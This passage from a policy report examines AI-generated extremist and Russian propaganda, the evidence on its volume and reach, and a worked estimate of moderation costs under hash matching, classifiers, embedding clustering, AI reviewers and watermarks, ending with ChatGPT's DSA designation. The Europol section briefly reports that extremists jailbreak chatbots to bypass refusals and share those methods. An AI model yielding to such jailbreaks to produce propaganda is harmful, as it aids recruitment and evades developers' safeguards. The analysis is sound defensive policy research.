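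The Dutch recommendations go partly in the other direction. WODC asks the government to consider letting the ATKM send referrals, which would be quicker and give companies more time to respond. It also suggests examining whether the ATKM should be able to act against extremist material that falls short of the legal definition, for example as a trusted flagger under the DSA. This could cover some of the three-quarters of flagged items that lead to no order, but it would revive the objection that officials are using private rules against speech that the law allows.

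FRA and WODC agree that authorities need clearer guidance on specific measures. FRA suggests listing concrete measures in the law itself and wants safeguards against general monitoring. WODC wants criteria for when a decision is proportionate and for how to judge the results. Such guidance would have to cover how a company can look for previously unidentified terrorist content without inspecting everything its users upload.

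## AI-generated extremist and state propaganda found since 2023

Nobody knows how much propaganda people make with AI. The published evidence consists of an archive from 2023, two Europol reports that describe a trend without measuring it, and studies of particular campaigns. This evidence shows fairly clearly that people are producing more propaganda, but it is much weaker on whether anyone sees or believes the additional material.

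### The archive of 2023

Tech Against Terrorism's *Early Terrorist Adoption of Generative AI* reports that in 2023 the organisation collected more than 5,000 AI-generated images and other items from places online where terrorists and violent extremists gather. Some supported violent Islamist ideologies and others neo-Nazi ones. The total is equivalent to just over 1% of the 408,000 distinct items in GIFCT's hash database at the end of 2025, although the two collections have different inclusion rules.

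The organisation described its archive as a fraction of what was online, so the figure is a minimum. The figure also includes anything "shared in" extremist spaces, and a supporter may repost a picture that somebody else made for another purpose. Analysts can archive only what they recognise as AI-generated, so they would miss a picture that passes for an ordinary photograph. This gap has probably widened as image generators have improved.

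Wells (2024) recounts in *The Next Paradigm-Shattering Threat* that, despite the 5,000 items, Tech Against Terrorism found little evidence in November 2023 that terrorists were using generative AI systematically, and called their use "in its experimental phase". Wells considered the data set fairly small but thought it illustrated the most obvious use of the technology, making propaganda.

Early examples include a series of posters from a media outlet aligned with al-Qaeda and a guide to using AI tools securely that circulated in the summer of 2023. ICCT, a counter-terrorism research centre in The Hague, attributes the guide to Islamic State itself. *AI Caliphate* (Criezis, 2024) attributes what is apparently the same guide to a tech support group run by Islamic State supporters. The difference matters because officials rely heavily on lists of terrorist groups.

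ICCT also describes images and videos from the war in Gaza that ridiculed Israeli soldiers and seemed to come from a group affiliated with Hamas. They spread immediately, but mockery alone would not make them terrorist content.

### Europol's "unprecedented levels"

Every year Europol publishes an overview of terrorism in the EU, based largely on information from member states. *European Union Terrorism Situation and Trend Report 2025* (2025), which covers 2024, makes the strongest official statement on the subject, that the use of generative AI to create and spread propaganda and hate speech had reached "unprecedented levels", above all on the far right. Europol repeats this in several chapters but gives no figure for it, although it counts attacks, arrests and convictions by country.

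The word "unprecedented" is not very informative without a number. The public gained easy access to such tools only around the end of 2022, so almost any growth would have made 2024 a record year. The statement would be true whether far-right groups had made a few thousand more images than the year before or millions more.

Europol also wrote that people can generate propaganda so fast that it evades content moderation, and gave jailbreaking as an example. But jailbreaking and speed help propagandists overcome different obstacles. Jailbreaking means manipulating a chatbot into producing something its developer designed it to refuse, so it gets past the AI company's safeguards while the propaganda is being made. Speed helps later, when a platform's moderators have to deal with many new uploads. Someone who runs an unrestricted model on their own computer still benefits from speed, even though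 they don't need a jailbreak.

The claim about speed is plausible, but Europol doesn't report how long AI-generated items stay online compared with others. Researchers could measure this by rechecking a sample of both kinds after a week, as Conway and colleagues did for Islamic State's links in 2017.

Europol's *European Union Terrorism Situation and Trend Report 2026* (2026), which covers 2025, gives more detail on the kind of material involved. People used image, audio and video generators to make deepfakes, memes and animated pictures. Much of the output was hate speech and "awful but lawful" content rather than explicit terrorist content, which Europol attributes to most AI tools being trained not to create illegal material. Some users got around these restrictions with jailbreaks or careful wording, and shared their methods.

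That explanation is probably incomplete, because extremists also have reasons to stay within the law. Europol observes elsewhere in the report that some right-wing actors deliberately avoid openly extremist language, both to escape the police and to appeal to more people, and that borderline content often serves as an entry point to more explicit material. If they choose such content because it works, they would keep making it even with a model that refused no requests. In either case, removal orders do not cover much of the content Europol describes.

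According to the 2026 report, Europol and national authorities assessed 81,862 pieces of terrorism-related content in 2025 and sent 61,412 referrals to 99 hosting providers. These totals include the member states' work, so they are not comparable with the earlier figures for Europol's own unit. Europol does not report how many of the 81,862 were made with AI. The authorities assessed another 7,219 items as racism and xenophobia, a category closer to the hate speech that Europol describes as typical of AI-generated material. These items were about 8% of everything assessed, so even a large increase in AI-generated hate speech might barely show in the totals.

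Other parts of the report suggest slower growth than "unprecedented levels" might imply. Europol noted a "gradual increase" in jihadists' use of AI for propaganda, possibly because the jihadist scene is getting younger. Left-wing and anarchist extremists disagreed about whether to use AI, though some probably did.

Europol gives more space to another change in jihadist propaganda, the growing number of short videos made by individual supporters, who are often young. Meanwhile, Islamic State's official output stayed low in 2025, and production at Al-Azaim, its most prominent supporting outlet, fell sharply after the arrest of a core member. The supporters' videos typically combined scenes from official propaganda, news reports or video games with a jihadist hymn or part of a speech. Because these videos are mostly edited copies, a fingerprint may still match the borrowed part.

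### A pro-Russian website before and after AI

The best measurement of what AI does for a propagandist comes from outside terrorism. *Generative propaganda* (Wack, Ehrett and colleagues, 2025) examines DC Weekly, a website that posed as an American news outlet, with fictional journalists, and belonged to a Russian influence operation. The operation used it to plant invented stories, mostly about corruption in Ukraine, for others to repeat. Most of the articles were ordinary news taken from elsewhere, which made the site look real.

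Until 20 September 2023 the operators copied these articles almost word for word, replacing the original outlet's name with their own. After that date they used OpenAI's GPT-3 to rewrite them. The researchers could date the change because the operators carelessly left evidence of it in the published text. An article from the first day included a notice that GPT-3 had generated it, and others included generated comments about the slant the operators had requested, such as a cynical tone towards NATO.

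Before the switch to generated text, anyone could trace an article by searching for a sentence from it. Afterwards such searches found nothing, but the researchers could still match many articles to their sources because the facts, people and quotations were the same, the originals had appeared on the same day, and the operators had reused the original pictures. If the operators had generated new pictures too, one of the easiest clues would have disappeared.

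Wack and colleagues collected a nearly complete record of the site before the operation became public, and analysed the 22,889 articles it published between April and November 2023.

| | Before AI | After AI |
|---|---|---|
| Main sources | The Gateway Pundit and RT | Fox News and Russian state media |
| Text | Copied with small changes | Rewritten, sometimes translated |
| Articles per day, relative to the busier period before AI | 1 | 2.4 |
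| Mixture of topics within an article (entropy) | 0.29 | 0.45 |
| Average score for mentioning guns, June and October | 0.29 | 0.69 |
| Average score for mentioning crime, June and October | 0.61 | 0.83 |

The 2.4-fold increase is a cautious estimate because the site had slowed down in the two months before the switch, and a comparison with those months would have given a larger figure. The operators may have changed other things at the same time, such as their staff or budget, so AI may not account for the whole increase. Besides using the model for writing, they had it score news stories for importance, which presumably helped them decide which ones to rewrite.

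The evidence that the site covered more subjects is less direct. Entropy measures how evenly an article is divided among 28 topics identified by software. An article about a single topic scores zero, and the score rises as the article mixes more topics. The researchers averaged the scores of individual articles, so the increase shows that a typical article touched on more topics, but doesn't directly show that the site published a wider range of articles. They describe the increase from 0.29 to 0.45 as almost a doubling, but it is only about 55%. The change of sources is better evidence. Before AI, the operators needed articles that already had the right slant, which limited them to a few partisan outlets. Once they had a model to add the slant, they could start from mainstream news.

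To test persuasion, the researchers showed articles from the site to American adults in an online survey and analysed 880 responses. They randomly chose ten articles from each period, all about Russia's invasion of Ukraine so that a change of subject could not explain any difference. Participants rated how much they agreed with an article's main claim and how credible they found the website. Articles from both periods raised agreement substantially. The older ones were slightly more persuasive, but the difference was not statistically significant, and participants rated the site equally credible whichever period the articles came from.

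This result makes a large loss of persuasiveness unlikely, though a survey of this size could miss a small difference between the two sets of articles. *How persuasive is AI-generated propaganda?* (Goldstein, Chao and colleagues, 2024) had already compared GPT-3's articles with those of foreign propagandists and found that GPT-3 could write highly persuasive ones. Both studies tested a model that is now several generations old, so they are more likely to understate than to overstate what a propagandist can do in 2026.

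The operation continued after the BBC and researchers at Clemson University exposed DC Weekly in December 2023. Within months, similar sites appeared, using the same methods and posing as news outlets from other American cities. Like a new Telegram channel, a new site has to attract its own readers, but AI can fill it with articles from the first day.

### The argument that attention is the limit

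A propagandist who can make 2.4 times as many articles doesn't automatically get 2.4 times as many readers. Simon, Altay and Mercier (2023) used this point in *Misinformation reloaded?* to argue that fears about generative AI and misinformation were overblown. They reasoned that more supply leads to more consumption only if misinformation is scarce or people are looking for some that they cannot find, and neither seemed to be the case. False stories were already plentiful and free, yet the average internet user read very few of them. A small, very active group read most of them, and its members stood out for their strong partisanship or distrust of institutions, not for special access to false stories.

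They made a similar argument about quality. People could fake photographs long before AI, and most people get their news from a handful of mainstream outlets, where they would never see a better fake. AI can also improve reliable journalism. Because reliable content is much more common than misinformation, AI would have to increase the appeal of misinformation 20 to 100 times as much as that of reliable content to shift the balance toward misinformation. The main limit on messages tailored to individuals was the cost of reaching people, which generative AI does not reduce.

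Simon and Altay returned to the question after the 2024 elections. *Don't Panic Yet* (2025) concluded that the predicted large effects had not happened and that politicians' willingness to lie had mattered more. It also cited field experiments on political campaigning, which test persuasion in real life rather than in a survey. Across 40 such experiments in the United States, campaign contact and advertising had an average effect of zero on candidate choice in general elections. In another study, 1.7 million persuadable voters saw an average of 754 political advertisements each over eight months, with minimal impact.

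In the survey of DC Weekly's readers, a single article substantially changed people's answers. This does not necessarily contradict the field experiments, because the survey gave people an article and asked about it straight away, whereas in an election campaign most people scroll past the message, hear the opposing side and have weeks to forget both. The survey shows that AI-written propaganda can work on someone who reads it, while the field experiments show that political messages seldom change what people do. The field experiments tested messages made by people, however, so they do not rule out that AI could write better ones.

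Repetition might get around the limit. People are more likely to believe a claim they have heard before, which psychologists call the illusory truth effect. Propagandists exploit it by posting the same text from many accounts, a tactic known as CopyPasta. *The persuasive potential of AI-paraphrased information at scale* examines what happens when AI rewords the text each time. Readers may mistake the reworded posts for independent opinions, and software that searches for identical text will not connect them. Simon and Altay doubt that the illusory truth effect is strong outside the laboratory. It disappears when people distrust the source, and repeating Donald Trump's false statements made Republicans more likely to believe them but Democrats less likely. These findings are reassuring about the general public, but less so about groups that already trust the speaker.

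Terrorist propaganda also fits the argument about supply less well than ordinary misinformation does. Misleading political stories are mostly legal and stay online, so there is no shortage for AI to fill. Terrorist material is scarcer because companies and police keep removing it and police arrest the people who make it. If supporters can't find enough of it, AI could meet a demand that Simon, Altay and Mercier would not expect for misinformation. Home-made jihadist videos increased while official output was low, which is consistent with this but doesn't show that viewers watched more in total.

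A small average effect is also less of an obstacle to a terrorist group than to a political party. If a million people saw a video and it moved one in 100,000 of them towards violence, that would be ten people. This could be a disaster, yet the average effect would be far too small for any survey or field experiment to detect. Simon, Altay and Mercier wrote about misinformation in wealthy democracies, and their evidence has little bearing on such rare cases.

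In 2023, they also set aside the possibility that chatbots might form relationships with people and then feed them misinformation, calling it entirely speculative. Europol now reports that terrorists and violent extremists have used bots and chatbots to boost recruitment and engage with people online. It does not say how many cases there were or give evidence of how well this worked. But a chatbot that holds a conversation does reduce the effort of reaching people, at least once someone has replied, and in their argument that effort was fixed.

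### Volume, quality and reach

Volume has clearly increased, though the size of the increase is known for only one site. Among earlier operations, Russia's Internet Research Agency published almost 1,000 items a week with a team of 400 at its height during the 2016 American election campaign, according to *Large language models can consistently generate high-quality content for election disinformation operations*. DC Weekly averaged about 650 articles a week over the eight months that Wack and colleagues studied. How many people ran it is unknown, and most of its articles were copied or rewritten, whereas the agency's staff produced blogs, memes, comments and fake personas. AI could save much more work for an operation that used to write everything itself than it did for a site that already copied.

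The number of propagandists may also be growing. In Axios' *Foreign disinformation enters AI-powered era* (2025), an investigator at Alethea, a company that detects disinformation, said that AI had lowered the cost of entry enough for many more firms to offer influence campaigns as a service.

The EU's referral figures show no surge. The 61,412 referrals in 2025 average about 5,100 a month, close to the monthly average that national authorities have sent through PERCI since January 2024. But analysts can refer only what they find and have time to assess, so the figure might stay flat even if the amount of propaganda doubled.

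The evidence on quality is best for written text. DC Weekly's operators used AI to turn Russian state media into English articles that readers found as credible as the site's copied ones. Realistic fakes may be less central than the public debate suggests. Daepp (2025) and eight co-authors interviewed fact-checkers, journalists and officials in Taiwan, and producers and opponents of propaganda in India. They found that deception was neither the main reason for using AI nor the main way it had an effect, and that the word "deepfakes" had too much influence on which countermeasures people prioritized. Some of the AI-generated propaganda they classified was openly presented as such, so labeling it as AI-generated would do little to counter it.

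Reach appears to have changed least. The Internet Research Agency's posts reached an estimated 126 million Facebook users without generative AI, and researchers still disagree about their effect. CyberScoop reported that Meta's analysts did not see real users doing much to amplify the fake news outlets built by Doppelganger, a persistent Russian campaign that experimented with AI. DC Weekly's most successful story falsely claimed that Ukraine's president had bought luxury yachts. Tens of thousands of people repeated it on social media, including members of the US Congress. The operators had crafted that story carefully, and the mass-produced articles around it served mainly as background.

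The operators of Operation Overload, a pro-Russian campaign that uses free AI tools, email examples of their fakes to hundreds of newsrooms and fact-checking organisations and ask them to investigate, according to Reader Supported News' *A Pro-Russia Disinformation Campaign Is Using Free AI Tools*. Even a published debunking shows the fake to new readers. The tactic suggests that the campaign lacks a large audience of its own. How long the fakes stay online depends partly on the platform. Bluesky suspended 65% of the campaign's fake accounts, while researchers found that X had done very little.

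None of these studies compared a campaign's audience before and after it adopted AI. Wack and colleagues had every article on DC Weekly but did not report how many people read them. Platforms have audience figures for their own services. If they published how many people viewed the propaganda they removed, and what share of those views went to items they knew were AI-generated, outsiders could see whether the extra output was reaching anyone.

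## A worked example: one message in ten thousand generated versions

We can estimate how much work generated propaganda would create for the people who remove it, although nobody has measured how many people see it.

Suppose an admirer of a bomber writes a message that praises the attack and urges readers to repeat it. An AI model turns the message into 10,000 versions, each with its own wording and picture, and he posts them all on one large platform. The case is invented, and so are these assumptions:

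- Every version is clearly terrorist content.
- The platform's users publish 100 million posts in the same period, including the 10,000, and all the others are lawful.
- A person needs ten minutes to assess a post.
- Each version appears once, except where the text gives another number.

The first assumption is generous to the removal system, because a model that writes 10,000 variations would also produce plenty of borderline ones.

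### Assessing every version by hand

In 2023 the EU IRU judged about 44 items a day suitable for referral. At that rate it would need 227 days to get through the 10,000 versions, doing nothing else. If each assessment took ten minutes, the 10,000 would take about 1,670 hours, roughly one analyst's working year.

National authorities add capacity. By Europol's count, they sent 35,164 referrals through PERCI in the second half of 2023, more than twice the Commission's minimum figure. At that rate, about 193 a day, they could refer 10,000 items in 52 days. But many of those referrals may have concerned copies of the same item, which need only one full assessment. Removal orders would take far longer. The Dutch authority issues about 14 a month, so it would need almost 60 years to issue a separate order for each of the 10,000 versions.

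An analyst who has read 50 versions will recognise the next one faster. If the average fell to one minute, reviewing all 10,000 would take 167 hours, about a month's work. But each new version would still add to the work, and somebody would have to find it first. If the model needs five seconds per version, the admirer can generate another 10,000 in 14 hours, which would give the analysts another month's work.

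### The ceiling on hash matching

Hash matching saves work only when the same version appears more than once. If people post each of *V* versions *r* times, the platform receives *V* × *r* uploads. The first upload of each version needs a new decision, so matching can stop at most *V* × (*r* − 1) uploads, or (*r* − 1)/*r* of the total.

| Uploads per version (*r*) | Total uploads | Most that matching can stop | Fresh decisions |
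|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10,000 | 0% | 10,000 |
| 2 | 20,000 | 50% | 10,000 |
| 5 | 50,000 | 80% | 10,000 |
| 100 | 1,000,000 | 99% | 10,000 |

Matching can stop a very large share of uploads without reducing the number of decisions people have to make. Based on Facebook's counts of uploads and versions of the Christchurch video, matching could stop at most about 99.9% of uploads, though the two counts have different bases.

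Facebook actually blocked at upload about 80% of the copies it found. The formula assumes that reviewers identify a version before its second copy arrives, but in practice people upload more copies while reviewers are still looking for the first.

The average also hides differences between versions. If 9,900 versions appear once and the other 100 appear 1,000 times each, there are 109,900 uploads and the ceiling is 91%. Matching would stop most copies of the versions that people chose to repost, which probably have the largest audiences. It would not stop the other 9,900, some of which could still reach many people if the platform recommended them.

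### What a classifier finds among 100 million posts

A platform can use a classifier to find versions that nobody has identified yet. A classifier is a model that learns from labelled examples and gives each new post a score. The platform chooses a threshold and treats posts that score above it as suspicious.

Suppose the classifier detects 95% of forbidden posts and wrongly flags only 0.1% of lawful ones:

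- correct alarms: 10,000 × 95% = 9,500
- false alarms: 99,990,000 × 0.1% ≈ 100,000
- precision, the share of alarms that are correct: 9,500 / 109,500 ≈ 9%

The classifier wrongly flags only one lawful post in a thousand, but there are 9,999 lawful posts for every forbidden one, so more than nine out of ten posts it flags are lawful.

Spending ten minutes on each alarm would take about 18,250 hours, eleven times as long as assessing the 10,000 versions. This comparison slightly understates the classifier's usefulness, because the manual estimate assumes that someone has already found the versions. An analyst would have to read 10,000 randomly chosen posts to find one version, but only 11 or 12 alarms.

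Shenkman, Thakur and Llansó (2021), in *Do You See What I See?*, warned that claims such as "99.9% accuracy" mean little for rare content. In this example, the classifier finds 9,500 versions and is right 99.9% of the time. A program that called every post lawful would be right more often, 99.99% of the time, without finding any versions.

Even if the classifier caught all 10,000 versions, precision would still be about 9%. If it instead made a tenth as many false alarms, precision would rise to 49%. If forbidden posts were more common, with 50,000 of them, precision would be about 32%.

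A false-alarm rate of 0.1% is also hard to demonstrate. *When Agents Persuade* (2026) tested a propaganda detector on articles written by three language models. The detector caught 99% of the propaganda articles by GPT-4o and Mistral 3 and 77% of those by Llama 3.1. It wrongly flagged none of GPT-4o's ordinary articles, but 14.4% of Llama's and 24.5% of Mistral's. Llama's wrongly flagged articles used more rhetorical techniques than its other ordinary articles, which suggests that a forceful opinion column would be at particular risk of being flagged.

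These rates would be lower across a whole platform, since a holiday photo is easier to clear than a news-style article. But the Llama test included only 553 ordinary articles, so even if the detector had flagged none of them, its true false-alarm rate could have been as high as 0.5% (at 95% confidence, the upper limit is roughly three divided by the number of articles). That rate would produce half a million false alarms on 100 million posts.

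### Matching by meaning

The 10,000 versions have no file in common, but software can still compare what they mean. A language model converts each text into an embedding, a list of several hundred numbers, in such a way that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. The software then treats two lists as arrows and calculates the cosine of the angle between them, which is 1 if they point the same way and 0 if they are at right angles. With lists of only two numbers:

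- (3, 4) and (4, 3): (3 × 4 + 4 × 3) / (5 × 5) = 0.96
- (3, 4) and (4, −3): (3 × 4 − 4 × 3) / (5 × 5) = 0

The slogans on the library's fox and owl posters should have similar embeddings even if they share no words. Some models also give a sentence and its translation similar embeddings.

Comparing every post with every other would be impractical, because 100 million posts form about five quadrillion pairs. *Language Mutations Sustain the Persistences of Conspiracy Theories on Social Media* (2026) describes a shortcut in which the software fetches the ten posts most similar to each post, then keeps doubling that number until the least similar post fetched falls below a set similarity threshold.

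*TeleTwin* (Antonakaki and Ioannidis, 2026) tested matching by meaning on real posts from up to 195 public Telegram channels that covered the Middle East. It added invented campaigns to these, each with 5 to 20 channels that published ordinary news and AI-written versions of one fictional claim. A search for identical text found copied messages perfectly but did no better than chance once every channel had its own wording. Matching by meaning found every campaign whose channels pushed the claim four times a day, even when half of them wrote in Russian and half in English. It wrongly flagged at most 0.3% of the real channels at a setting that caught 80% of a campaign's channels.

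Quieter campaigns were much harder to find. When each channel pushed a vague claim only once a day, at most one of the ten most suspicious channels belonged to the campaign. In the hardest case, catching 80% of the campaign's channels meant wrongly flagging 16.6% of real channels. These errors affected 30% of channels on alternative geopolitics and 29% of those that collect open-source intelligence, but only 2% of Palestinian and Arab channels and no Israeli ones.

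Software that compared words instead of meanings produced a different pattern. During the Iran–Israel war of June 2025, it wrongly flagged five of the eight Israeli channels (62.5%). The percentage is imprecise because the sample is so small, but the two results show that one detector can wrongly flag a community that another does not. The channels most at risk relayed the same news agencies or echoed one another, as lawful news outlets routinely do.

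Detection may also get harder as ordinary users let AI write more of their posts. Antonakaki and Ioannidis built a simulated Telegram in which AI wrote everything, and every detector failed on it. By their measure, the simulated channels resembled one another about 40 times as much as the real ones did, so a campaign no longer stood out.

### Reviewing clusters instead of posts

Once software has grouped similar posts, a person can assess each group instead of every post. The groups need checking first, because similar wording does not prove a common source. *TIBlender* (2026), a system that tracks cyber threats on four platforms, groups posts by meaning and by shared technical traces. A language model then splits any group that mixes separate campaigns.

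The similarity threshold is also a matter of judgement. *Amplification to Synthesis* (2026) linked tweets with a cosine above 0.82, while Antonakaki and Ioannidis required at least 0.85. A lower threshold catches more versions but also more unrelated posts. *Language Mutations* put posts in the same group if a chain of similar pairs connected them, so posts at opposite ends of a long chain could differ considerably.

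Suppose the software puts 9,000 of the versions into 20 clusters of 450, and a reviewer reads 30 random posts from each. That takes 100 hours instead of 1,500. The other 1,000 versions still need individual assessments, which take 167 hours. If another 10,000 versions fell into the same clusters, the reviewer would have almost no extra work.

The samples still leave room for serious mistakes. Even if all 30 posts in a sample are terrorist content, up to about 10% of the cluster could be lawful, at 95% confidence. Across clusters with 9,000 posts, about 900 could be lawful, such as news reports that quote the message. To lower the limit to 1%, the reviewer would have to read about 200 posts from each cluster, which would take roughly 670 hours in total.

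A small sample is therefore a better basis for steps the platform can easily reverse, such as no longer recommending the posts, than for deletion. National authorities could not rely on a sample for removal orders, because they have to identify each item and justify its removal.

### AI reviewers

The cost of a moderation decision has fallen sharply because a general language model can now judge a post against a platform's rule. *AI vs. Human Moderators* (Levi, Levi and colleagues, 2025) compared six models with professional reviewers on 1,500 social media videos. The researchers work for Zefr, a company that helps advertisers avoid unsuitable content. One of the two best models cost $28 for the whole set, or about 2 cents a video, while the human reviewers cost $974, or about 65 cents a video.

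The people were still more accurate, scoring 0.98 on F1 against 0.91 for the best models. F1 combines precision with the share of risky videos found. All the models classified a Japanese video about caffeine addiction as drug-related, and two made the same mistake with a lawn-care company's video titled "grass dealer". The models were generally weaker in languages other than English. Most of the questions were fairly factual, such as whether a video featured alcohol, and it is harder to judge whether a video glorifies terrorism.

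Models also make very different kinds of mistakes. *Safety-Flag* (Hu, 2026) tested 13 of them on about 1,400 items, half of them harmful. Llama-3.1-8B wrongly flagged 85% of the harmless items, while OLMo-2-7B missed 54% of the harmful ones. GPT-4.1-mini had the lowest false-alarm rate among the general-purpose models, at 6%, but missed a quarter of the harmful items. Most of these models were small, and some of the harmless items were meant to look dangerous. The leading models of late 2026 would probably do much better on ordinary posts, but we can't tell from this test how much better.

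An AI reviewer could check the classifier's 109,500 alarms for about $2,000, whereas people would cost about $71,000 at Zefr's rates. Suppose it makes mistakes as often as GPT-5.4-mini did in Hu's test, wrongly flagging 9.7% of harmless items and missing 19.4% of harmful ones. If its mistakes are independent of the classifier's, the result is:

| | Forbidden versions | Lawful posts |
|---|---|---|
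| Flagged by the classifier | 9,500 | 100,000 |
| Confirmed by the AI reviewer | 7,660 | 9,700 |

Precision rises from 9% to 44%. But if the platform deleted everything the AI reviewer confirmed, it would remove 9,700 lawful posts and leave more than 2,300 versions online. If people checked the confirmed posts first, they would need about 2,900 hours. The real result could be worse, because two models may well misclassify the same posts.

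A platform could ask people to check only the cases where the AI is unsure. Hu found that when people took over the half of the items on which a model was least confident, the error rate on the rest fell for every model. But checking half of 109,500 alarms would still take more than 9,000 hours. All six general-purpose models that anyone can download were overconfident, so they would decide some cases themselves that they should have sent to people. A simple statistical correction made their confidence much more realistic without changing any verdict.

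How many cases to pass on also depends on how bad a mistake is compared with a human review. *LLM Performance Predictors* (2026) tested cases in which a review was weighted at 40% to 90% of a mistake. At those weights, review is worthwhile only when the AI is quite likely to be wrong. But deleting a journalist's report or leaving incitement online is usually much more serious than a ten-minute review. If a mistake is 50 times as bad as a review, a person should see every case with more than a 2% chance of error.

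Meta is already replacing human reviewers with AI on a large scale. *Meta plans to replace 90% of content review staff with AI* (Hutchinson, 2026) reports that AI did half of the company's content review in June 2026, and that Meta expected this share to grow by the end of the year. Meta says its latest systems make 13% fewer mistakes than people and find 10% more violations. *Meta’s Content Moderation Said to Be Severely Broken* (Dupré, 2026) reports that employees told the *Guardian* the systems often miss nuance, especially outside English, and remove posts they should leave up.

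Both accounts could be true, because the average could improve while results in some languages get worse. A company may also make more decisions when each one costs less. If Meta made twice as many decisions with 13% fewer mistakes per hundred, the total number of mistakes would rise by 74%. Users may then struggle to get mistakes corrected. *Meta's AI moderation is wrongly banning accounts* (Constantin, 2026) reported that people who lose their accounts by mistake can often appeal only to another AI system, which may misunderstand the post in the same way.

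### Limits on new accounts and recommendations

A platform can also restrict how often a new account may post and how many people see its posts. These limits don't depend on what the posts say, so they apply to each new version without further work. Suppose, using invented numbers, that new accounts may publish five posts a day. One account would need 2,000 days to publish all ten thousand versions, so a campaign that wanted to publish them in one day would need 2,000 accounts. If the platform also showed each post to no more than 50 people until the account had built up a record, the campaign would get at most 500,000 views.

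They also restrict the audience, which AI doesn't make easier to reach. Telegram's removal of Islamic State accounts in 2019 worked for a similar reason.

Several platforms restricted AI-generated posts in 2026, according to Compare the Cloud's *Seven Major Platforms Have Independently Moved to Demote AI-Generated Content*. Snapchat stopped recommending wholly AI-generated videos in its Spotlight feed in August, and LinkedIn began using classifiers to recommend low-quality AI posts less often. In January, YouTube closed 16 channels under its policy on inauthentic content. Those channels averaged more than two million subscribers, so limits on new accounts would not have affected them. The article does not report how much any of these steps reduced the audience for such content.

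Limits on new accounts would also affect an exiled journalist with a new channel or a witness who joins a platform to post footage of an attack. A delay does less damage than deletion, but it could still deprive them of most of their audience while the event was in the news.

### Provenance marks

A provenance mark can show that a picture came from an AI tool, even if nobody has seen the picture before. One type is signed metadata, which the tool attaches to the file. Another is an invisible watermark, a pattern of tiny changes throughout the picture that a detector can look for later.

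Gowal, Bunel and colleagues (2025), in *SynthID-Image*, describe Google's watermark, which the company had already added to more than ten billion images and video frames. They took a version offered to partners and tested it on 10,000 images, using 30 kinds of ordinary alteration. The detector found 99.98% of the marked images with a false-alarm rate of 0.1%, and 99.72% when every alteration was at its strongest. The best competing system found 91% and 83% respectively. Google DeepMind was testing its own product, but the results show that a watermark can survive normal sharing.

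The mark could help a classifier even though it doesn't show whether a picture is lawful. Suppose all 10,000 versions carry a mark, along with 10% of all posts on the platform. If the classifier checked only marked posts, it would still find 9,500 versions and would raise about 10,000 false alarms instead of 100,000, which would raise precision from 9% to 49%. But if the admirer's model added no marks, the classifier would miss all of his versions. Marks can therefore help reviewers decide what to check first, but reviewers shouldn't skip a post because it has no mark.

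AI companies could also keep a fingerprint of every picture that their tools make. Singhi, Yadav and colleagues (2025) propose an encrypted database of this kind in *Provenance Detection for AI-Generated Images*. Even the first upload of a version could then match, which isn't possible with hash matching on platforms. But the match would show only where the picture came from. Gowal and colleagues point out that false matches increase as such a database grows, so companies would have to delete old entries.

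Platforms do not yet make good use of existing marks on AI-generated content. In autumn 2025 the publication Indicator put 516 AI-generated posts on five platforms that had promised to label such content, and the platforms labelled only 169. When Indicator repeated the test in March 2026 with more than 200 images and videos, LinkedIn and Pinterest labelled 67%, YouTube about half, TikTok about a third, and Instagram 15 of 105.

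Part of the problem is that companies do not read one another's marks. According to IPTC, which sets technical standards for news media, Instagram recognised some pictures from Meta's own AI tool, but LinkedIn, TikTok and YouTube did not, because they ignored the metadata field that Meta uses. The EU's duty to mark AI output will not help much if platforms do not read the marks.

### Which steps scale, and what they do to news and satire

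Suppose a television station reports on the campaign and shows one of the pictures, while a comedian uses AI to make a parody of the message. Both posts are lawful, but each tool puts them at risk in a different way.

| Step | Human work for the 10,000 versions | Extra work for a new version | Lawful posts most at risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Manual assessment | 1,670 hours | A full assessment | Posts that an analyst misreads |
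| Hash matching | 1,670 hours for first uploads | A full assessment, but none for copies | The news report, because it shows a known picture |
| Classifier, with people checking all alarms | 18,250 hours | One more alarm to check | Both, if people check too quickly |
| Classifier and AI reviewer, with people checking confirmed posts | 2,900 hours | At most one post to check | Both, especially outside English |
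| Clusters, with 30 posts checked in each | 270 hours | None if it joins a known cluster | Both, because they resemble the message |
| Limits on new accounts | Very little | None | Either one, if it comes from a new account |
| Provenance marks | None, but they decide nothing alone | None | The parody, if the platform demotes AI content |

The third column depends much less on the assumptions than the hours do. Manual assessment and hash matching do not scale to generated versions because a person must review each new one. Clustering and limits on new accounts do scale, but they pose a greater risk to lawful speech because they affect posts that nobody has read.

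A human reader would probably clear the report and the parody within ten minutes, but software has more trouble with them. *Evaluating Criterion-Conditioned Behaviour of Large Language Models in Content Moderation* (2026) gives examples of AI moderators flagging harmless posts that contained event-related wording, and finds that the models sometimes relied on broad ideas of safety instead of the rule they were given. Shenkman and colleagues recommend that platforms rarely use automated tools without human review, and that the law never require automated filtering.

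In this example, a platform could follow that advice without reading every version. Checking the clusters and the 1,000 leftover versions takes about 270 hours, compared with 1,670 for a full manual assessment. In the 1,400 hours saved, the same analyst could review about 8,400 posts that the software had restricted, starting with those whose authors had complained.

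## ChatGPT under EU law on platforms and AI

In the example of the 10,000 versions, an AI model had written all of them before a platform received the first. The company running the model might have been able to refuse to write them, but EU law has only begun to deal with such companies. On 31 August 2026 the European Commission placed ChatGPT, OpenAI's chatbot, under the DSA's strictest duties by classifying it as a search engine. That classification leaves unclear how far the duties extend to text that the model writes itself.

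### The designation of 31 August 2026

The DSA imposes extra duties on online platforms and search engines with at least 45 million average monthly users in the EU. OpenAI reported 159.1 million for ChatGPT over the six months to March 2026, about three and a half times the threshold and up from the 120.4 million it had reported six months earlier. Companies supply these figures themselves, and the Commission publishes them without endorsing how they were calculated. Until the decision, the category of very large online search engines included only Google Search and Microsoft's Bing, according to PPC Land's *ChatGPT faces EU risk rules after declaring 159.1 million users* (2026).

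Euronews reported that the Commission called ChatGPT a "hybrid service" that qualifies as a search engine because it responds to users' prompts and queries, including by searching the web. The DSA defines a search engine as a service that lets people search, in principle, all websites on any subject and returns results in any format, so a written summary with links can count as a result.

OpenAI must now assess the risks its service poses to society, including the spread of illegal content and threats to public security. It must do this every year and before introducing a function likely to have a critical impact on those risks, according to Slaughter and May's *ChatGPT, Reddit and Roblox join the DSA big leagues*. It must also reduce the risks it finds, undergo independent audits and give approved researchers access to data. The Commission can fine OpenAI up to 6% of its worldwide annual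 revenue. It supervises the company together with Coimisiún na Meán, the Irish media regulator, because OpenAI's main EU establishment is in Ireland.

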